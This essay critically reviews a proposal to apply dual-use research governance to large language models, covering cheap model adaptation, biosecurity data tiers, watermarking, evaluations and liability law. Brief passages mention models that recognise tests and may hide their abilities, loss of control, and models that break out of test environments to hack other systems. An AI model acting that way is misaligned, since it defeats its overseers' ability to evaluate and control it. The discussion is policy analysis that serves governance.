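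Their best-known example is Alpaca. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) describe in *Alpaca* how they made it for less than $600. They began with 175 instructions and answers written by people, and used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to generate 52,000 more for under $500. They then trained Meta's LLaMA 7B on this material, which took three hours on eight processors and cost under $100. In a blind comparison by five of the researchers, Alpaca won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89.

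The $600 paid only for the adaptation. Meta had already trained LLaMA, and OpenAI had trained the model that generated the examples. Taori and colleagues say that Alpaca "depends directly and critically on existing works". Their comparison used tasks such as writing emails and social media posts, so it is weak evidence about the harder skills a serious attack would need.

Grinbaum and Adomaitis liken this development to the Registry of Standard Biological Parts, a collection that made do-it-yourself biology easier. The comparison is apt, but it suggests that "replicate" is the wrong word, because people who assemble standard parts have not shown that they could make them.

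Making a leading model from scratch is far beyond an individual's means. Bengio and colleagues put the cost at hundreds of millions of dollars, several hundred thousand times the cost of Alpaca. LLaMA-2, which Grinbaum and Adomaitis cite as evidence of growing ease, came from Meta, one of the world's largest technology companies. In the making of such models, AI resembles nuclear technology more than they allow, because few organisations have the resources to do it.

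The resemblance ends once a developer releases a model's parameters, because anyone can then copy the model, which is impossible with plutonium. Bengio and colleagues add that users can more easily remove an open-weight model's safeguards and run it where nobody monitors them. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months, so an ability that one company withholds may soon be free to download. Anthropic expected abilities like those of Mythos Preview to spread before long.

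Grinbaum and Adomaitis were right that access would be wide, but individuals have it mainly because large developers release models. This makes oversight somewhat more practical than they suggest. Reviewers could focus on the few organisations that train leading models and on their release decisions, although they would still miss later adaptations.

Smaller teams also make release decisions. Taori and colleagues recognised that publishing their method could help people with bad intentions, but judged that the benefits to research were greater. They weighed risks against benefits much as DURC requires, although they were also the ones who wanted to publish. They later took down Alpaca's public demonstration, partly because its content filters were inadequate.

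### Risks missing from the table

Most of the harms in the table are disinformation, fraud and cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues cover all three, with better evidence than was available in 2023. They report that in experiments, AI-generated content can change people's beliefs as effectively as human writing, but that its use for manipulation was not yet widespread. Criminals and state-linked groups were already using AI in cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues also discuss the table's concerns about hidden errors and dependence in chapters on reliability and human autonomy.

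The table has no separate row for two of the most serious risks that Bengio and colleagues stress. One is help with biological and chemical weapons. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. Grinbaum and Adomaitis mention AI-designed toxic molecules elsewhere but leave them out of the table, which they adapted from rules about dangerous pathogens. If the degree of harm is what matters, as Koplin argues, a row for weapons is easier to justify than a row for insulting language.

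The other is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. The entry on unpredictable behaviour comes closest to covering it. Loss of control fits awkwardly into dual use because it can happen without a malicious user. It also makes review harder, since models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and so may pass a test without revealing what they can do.

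### More selective tools

Language researchers had begun looking for their own criteria before the article appeared. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) defines dual use as the malicious reuse of research products developed without harmful intent. This definition excludes both unintended harms, such as gender bias in machine translation, and tools whose main use is harmful.

Kaffee and colleagues based their definition partly on a survey from April to June 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Of the 48 people who completed it, 77 per cent considered dual use at least somewhat important to their research, but only 46 per cent thought about it often or always. Nearly a third took no steps to prevent misuse. Kaffee and colleagues acknowledge that people interested in the subject were more likely to finish the survey, so researchers in general may have paid even less attention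 to dual use.

Kaffee and colleagues also wrote a checklist of eight questions. The first five cover a product's intended use and whether anyone could use it for surveillance, military purposes, oppression or manipulation. The other three cover prevention, ethics training and review by an ethics board. Their definition is narrower than the table, but the checklist is hardly more selective than the table, because its questions also cover what someone "can" do with the work. It leaves out crime, which they considered too broad, so it could easily miss the criminal hacking that a model like Mythos Preview makes easier. The checklist is mainly useful for making researchers think about misuse before they publish.

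Brenneis (2024), in *Generative KI und Dual-Use*, argues that assessments of dual use in computing must rest on case studies, because people can easily adapt software to good and bad purposes. This is a good reason to review particular models in particular settings rather than LLMs as a class. Brenneis (2025), in *Assessing dual use risks in AI research*, recommends starting the assessment early in a project, because AI is difficult to govern, and suggests methods such as checklists, pre-registration (recording a study's plan before it begins) and ethics committees similar to those in medicine.

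The biological categories transfer much better to AI models that work on biology. For each outcome in the 2024 US policy, Pannu and colleagues describe the abilities a model would need. For host range, one ability is designing proteins that turn an animal pathogen into a human one. Researchers could develop a test for that, whereas "low cost" describes nearly every small model. Pannu and colleagues also want developers to set danger thresholds in advance and decide what to do if a model reaches them.

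In *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026) propose a review before training begins. Developers would need one if they could reasonably expect a model to have a dangerous ability of this kind, or planned to train it on sensitive data. Hanke and colleagues expect only a small fraction of biological models to need this review. Early review suits these models because developers often build them for a known purpose. EVEScape, for instance, predicts which viral mutations can evade immunity. General-purpose models acquire abilities that nobody planned, so a reviewer can learn much less from their designs.

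The criterion for sensitive data comes from Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, who sort data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs):

- BDL-0 contains the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions.
- BDL-1 covers data that could teach a model the general make-up of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have nuclei.
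- BDL-2 covers traits such as host range and evasion of detection, in virus families that could cause pandemics in animals.
- BDL-3 covers transmissibility, severity of disease, and resistance to immunity or treatment, in families likely to infect humans.
- BDL-4 covers variants with greater transmissibility, virulence or immune evasion than known natural strains, in families likely to cause human pandemics.

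Controls would tighten with each level. For especially sensitive data, researchers would send their code to a secure computing facility and receive only results that had passed a check. The restrictions would apply to newly created data, and governments would lift them for a pathogen causing a major outbreak.

Bloomfield and colleagues have some experimental support for controlling data. Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, performed poorly on tasks involving human viruses after its developers excluded viruses that infect organisms with cell nuclei from its training data. Further training on human viruses improved its predictions. But Bloomfield and colleagues based their tiers on the assumption that experimental data on how viruses behave are especially important, and some models already predict viral fitness from genetic sequences alone. If models can learn enough from sequences, the tiers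 will need revision.

The data tiers would leave the spell-checker unrestricted because it learns from ordinary text. They would also fail to address the hacking ability that led to restrictions on Mythos Preview, which Anthropic attributes to general skill in coding and reasoning. A developer could exclude all data on dangerous viruses from training and still produce a model that can break into computers.

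## The five recommendations and what became of them

Grinbaum and Adomaitis end with five recommendations because they think overly general principles of risk governance have little effect. None of the recommendations refers to the seven categories, so they could be sound even if the table is not.

### Testing and publication

Grinbaum and Adomaitis first ask for standardised benchmarks that measure how far people could deliberately abuse a model, and for red-teaming by independent human testers to find unintentional harm. They want developers to publish the results alongside the model. They call evaluation a cornerstone of DURC and note that people who disagreed about which models the EU should regulate agreed that testing is important.

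The recommendation leaves out what should happen if a model does badly. A biological review can end in refusal, as one of the four P3CO reviews did, but publishing results "alongside the model" implies that the developer will release it. The results can also be dual use, because a detailed account of how testers got a model to help with an attack would be useful to attackers.

The EU's AI Act has required some of this testing since August 2025. The requirement applies to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations does. Developers must evaluate these models by standardised methods, try to make them misbehave, and reduce the serious risks they find. The Act itself lets a company's own staff do the testing, and the detailed results go to regulators rather than the public.

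In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology drafted guidance called *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1). It is closer to DURC because it recommends that developers anticipate misuse early and hold a model back until they have the risk under control, a decision missing from the article's recommendation. The NIST guidance is voluntary, however.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows that outside evaluators can learn a lot about a company but may be able to publish little of it. It covers how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research rather than misuse, but it raises the same questions about independence and publication. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the evaluators spent over eleven weeks at the company, interviewed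 staff about fifteen times and took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this was confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions, and it listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

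Anthropic's reason may be good. If methods for accelerating AI research would be dangerous for others to have, they resemble the details that the NSABB wanted to keep out of the bird flu papers. But the NSABB was a government board with no stake in the papers, whereas Anthropic was redacting an assessment of itself and also had commercial reasons for secrecy. An outsider can't tell which reason explains a particular redaction.

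Even so, the evaluators' access was useful, because without it outsiders would not have known how uncertain Anthropic was. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the company was less sure in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two and it called a higher figure plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

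According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. An auditor hired by a developer has an incentive to please it. In September, the advocacy group ARI joined other organisations in urging Senate leaders to make audits mandatory and independent (ARI, 2026).

### Training data

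The second recommendation is to evaluate datasets and train on high-quality data. Grinbaum and Adomaitis give two reasons: models reproduce or amplify the biases in their data, particularly against marginalised groups, and a model trained on books will produce very different text from one trained on online forums.

This is reasonable advice for making a better model, but it has little to do with misuse. Grinbaum and Adomaitis do not distinguish between good data and safe data. A model trained on accurate virology textbooks would probably help a would-be attacker more than one trained on forum gossip. The important question for DURC is whether a model can learn a dangerous ability from the data, which the Biosecurity Data Levels address directly.

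European law has only partly adopted the recommendation. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content. This requirement helps outsiders see what a model was trained on, but it doesn't set a standard for the quality of the data. The AI Act sets data standards for high-risk uses such as recruitment, where bias can do the most damage, but those rules do not apply yet.

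### Watermarks

Grinbaum and Adomaitis want watermarks because fraud and political manipulation are easier when people mistake a machine's words for a person's. They had already made a broader case for watermarks in *The Ethical Need for Watermarks in Machine-Generated Language* (2022), arguing that language models produce text without grasping its meaning, yet readers project thoughts and feelings onto them, which can lead to manipulation or emotional distress. They proposed a code of letters placed at equal intervals through the text. Such a code would be easy to find with software but fragile, since adding one letter shifts every letter after it.

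Most later watermarking methods work through the choice of words. In one that the 2024 article cites, by Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023), the software uses the previous word to divide the vocabulary at random into a "green" list and a "red" list, then nudges the model towards green words. The lists change with every word, so a reader notices nothing, but anyone who knows the rule can rebuild the lists and count the green words.

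If the lists are of equal size, about half the words in unmarked text will be green. For a text of T words with G green ones, the test statistic is

z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

Suppose 140 words out of 200 are green. Then z is about 5.7, which unmarked text would reach by chance about once in 100 million times. If someone replaces a quarter of the words at random, the expected number of green words falls to about 122.5, because each replacement also changes the lists for the following word. The score drops to 3.2, which about one unmarked text in 1,400 would reach by chance. A university that used that score as its threshold for many thousands of essays would accuse some innocent students.

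Grinbaum and Adomaitis want a watermark to be hidden from the user, easy to detect, and robust against editing. These aims conflict. A stronger watermark survives more editing but distorts the writing. A public detector makes checking easy, but it also lets someone keep editing a text until the detector no longer finds the mark. They cite Hanlin Zhang and colleagues (2023), who showed mathematically that, under plausible assumptions, an attacker can remove any watermark without spoiling the text. Grinbaum and Adomaitis accept that no watermark is guaranteed to work but still consider watermarks a necessary step.

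That is a fair position on casual use, because most people who pass off a chatbot's work as their own will not try very hard to hide it. It is much weaker against organised fraud and propaganda, which are the reasons Grinbaum and Adomaitis give for the recommendation. Users of an open-weight model can switch the watermark off, because the software adds it while generating the text. Their own table lists watermarks among the countermeasures that LLMs have outpaced.

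A hidden mark also doesn't help a reader who doesn't think to check for it. EU law addresses this with two duties for providers, which began to apply on 2 August 2026. They must mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way, as reliably as is technically feasible, and they must make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious. Systems already on the market got a few extra months to meet the marking duty.

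### Filtered language

The fourth recommendation is to avoid overpolicing and "sterilization" of language. Grinbaum and Adomaitis accept some filtering, and say that general chatbots should not give medical or legal advice. (When discussing watermarks, they worry that disclaimers would disturb users who are getting such advice, but there they presumably mean specialised systems.) But they fear that removing everything "toxic" will make chatbots' language bland. People imitate those they talk to, including machines, so their own language may become more banal too.

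They describe at least two problems. Filters make a model avoid subjects, but its stale literary devices probably come from its training. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) compared essays by people working alone, using basic GPT-3, or using a version trained on human feedback. Only the feedback-trained version made the essays more alike, and relaxing a filter would not change that.

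The same experiment counts against the fear about imitation, at least in the short run. The loss of variety came mainly from the model's contributions, while the text that people wrote themselves was as varied as before. Yakura and colleagues (2024) found more support for the fear in recordings of academic talks and podcasts, where words that ChatGPT uses often, such as "delve", became more common after its release. However, some speakers may have been reading scripts written with ChatGPT, and the spread of such words does not by itself show that language has become poorer.

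Grinbaum and Adomaitis admit that governance can hardly ever address the long-term effects of LLMs on language. DURC covers the short or medium term, while a model's influence on its users' values may go unnoticed for years. They therefore want to use DURC for a problem that they say it can barely address. Their call for proportionate controls is more useful in cybersecurity, where a filter that blocks discussion of attacks also obstructs people testing their own defences.

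### Responsibility for harm

The fifth recommendation asks for criteria and norms of shared responsibility. Grinbaum and Adomaitis describe a long chain of people who contribute to what a model does:

- programmers who design the foundation model, and others who design its control layers
- trainers who select the data
- the manufacturer of the finished system, and makers of plugins
- businesses that build services on the manufacturer's model
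- the final user

Regulators, independent evaluators and open-source platforms also share responsibility. Grinbaum and Adomaitis worry that, without clear norms, people will hold the chatbot itself responsible when it seems to lie or insult someone. They cite P3CO as a precedent for sharing responsibility, but it is a poor one because it guided decisions about grants and did not settle who should pay after an accident.

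A 2026 article in the journal *Research Ethics* cites Grinbaum and Adomaitis in support of spreading responsibility for DURC among researchers, employers, funders, publishers and governments. It adds that sharing responsibility does not dilute it, since a failure by any one of them can undermine the whole system. Grinbaum and Adomaitis, however, also want sharing to "remove the burden of duality from the manufacturer".

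Grinbaum and Adomaitis argue that researchers should not be held responsible for everything their creations might ever do. Unlimited liability treats a technology as an extension of its creator's body. Grinbaum called this the "infantilization of technology" in earlier work with Christopher Groves. Grinbaum and Adomaitis would limit researchers' responsibility, as we limit parents' responsibility for their children.

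The comparison with parents fails at an important point. Parents stop being responsible for their children because they grow into adults who can answer for themselves, but Grinbaum and Adomaitis insist that a digital agent is not a moral agent and "cannot assume responsibility". If the maker's responsibility shrinks as the model matures, someone else has to take it over, and it is unclear from the comparison who that would be.

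Lifting the burden from the maker also fits poorly with their claim that the potential for misuse is always present in the model. The maker put that potential there, can reduce it with safeguards, and chooses whether to release the model. A knife manufacturer has no comparable control over stabbings. These are reasons to give the maker a large share of the burden, if not all of it.

Their case is stronger for open-weight models. Developers cannot supervise strangers who adapt a downloaded copy, and they might stop releasing model weights openly if they were liable for everything those strangers did.

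### From the EU proposal to the SAFE AI Act

Grinbaum and Adomaitis cite the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, as an example of excessive liability. They say it makes the manufacturer responsible for every output of an LLM, including outputs the manufacturer could not have intended. This misreads the proposal, which generally still required a victim to show that the defendant was at fault, for example by breaking a duty of care. The proposal eased the burden of proof by letting courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that the fault had caused the harmful output. The defendant could rebut that presumption.

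The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is closer to what Grinbaum and Adomaitis describe, because it covers software and victims need not prove negligence, though they must still show a defect. The directive is due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Incidents involving AI agents have revived calls for a separate law. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal.

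Some US proposals go further. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported on a bill that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Three members of the House released draft text of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the act would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

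The clause addresses a situation that Grinbaum and Adomaitis hardly considered, though it looks like the liability they feared. When she announced the bill's outline, Representative Sara Jacobs complained of models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). In such a case there may be no malicious user. A company testing its own model has designed it, trained it and set it to work, so the company fills nearly every role in the chain. Sharing responsibility makes more sense when a customer misuses a finished product.

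### Self-regulation

Grinbaum and Adomaitis leave open whether their recommendations need binding rules. They cite a debate in bioethics in which David Resnik argued that self-regulation can work if scientists take part in good faith, while Michael Selgelid objected that it may rely too heavily on their ability to judge security risks. They also raise a doubt about self-regulation in AI, because companies would be policing risky products that they also have to promote. The *Research Ethics* article cites them for the claim that self-regulation in AI does not exist, but they mention voluntary commitments and an industry body, and say only that the results remain to be seen.

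Selgelid's objection has less force here than in biology, because AI companies employ people who understand the risks well. But the evidence so far mostly supports the doubt about commercial interest. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models. It reasoned that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped while others continued. The argument is not absurd, but it means a company may abandon a promise because of what its competitors do, as critics of self-regulation would expect.

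Anthropic now relies more on published risk reports. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was that a survey of model use provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of its sample size and the way its questions were framed. The report also relied substantially on non-public evidence, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Voluntary reporting did at least expose the company's reasoning to criticism.

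Companies also try to influence the rules that would replace self-regulation. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill put business interests ahead of safety and might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic had agreed to revise it.

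The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. It would also let the Commerce Secretary block a release. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three main bills before Congress, but most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect, and Congress has not passed any of the three.
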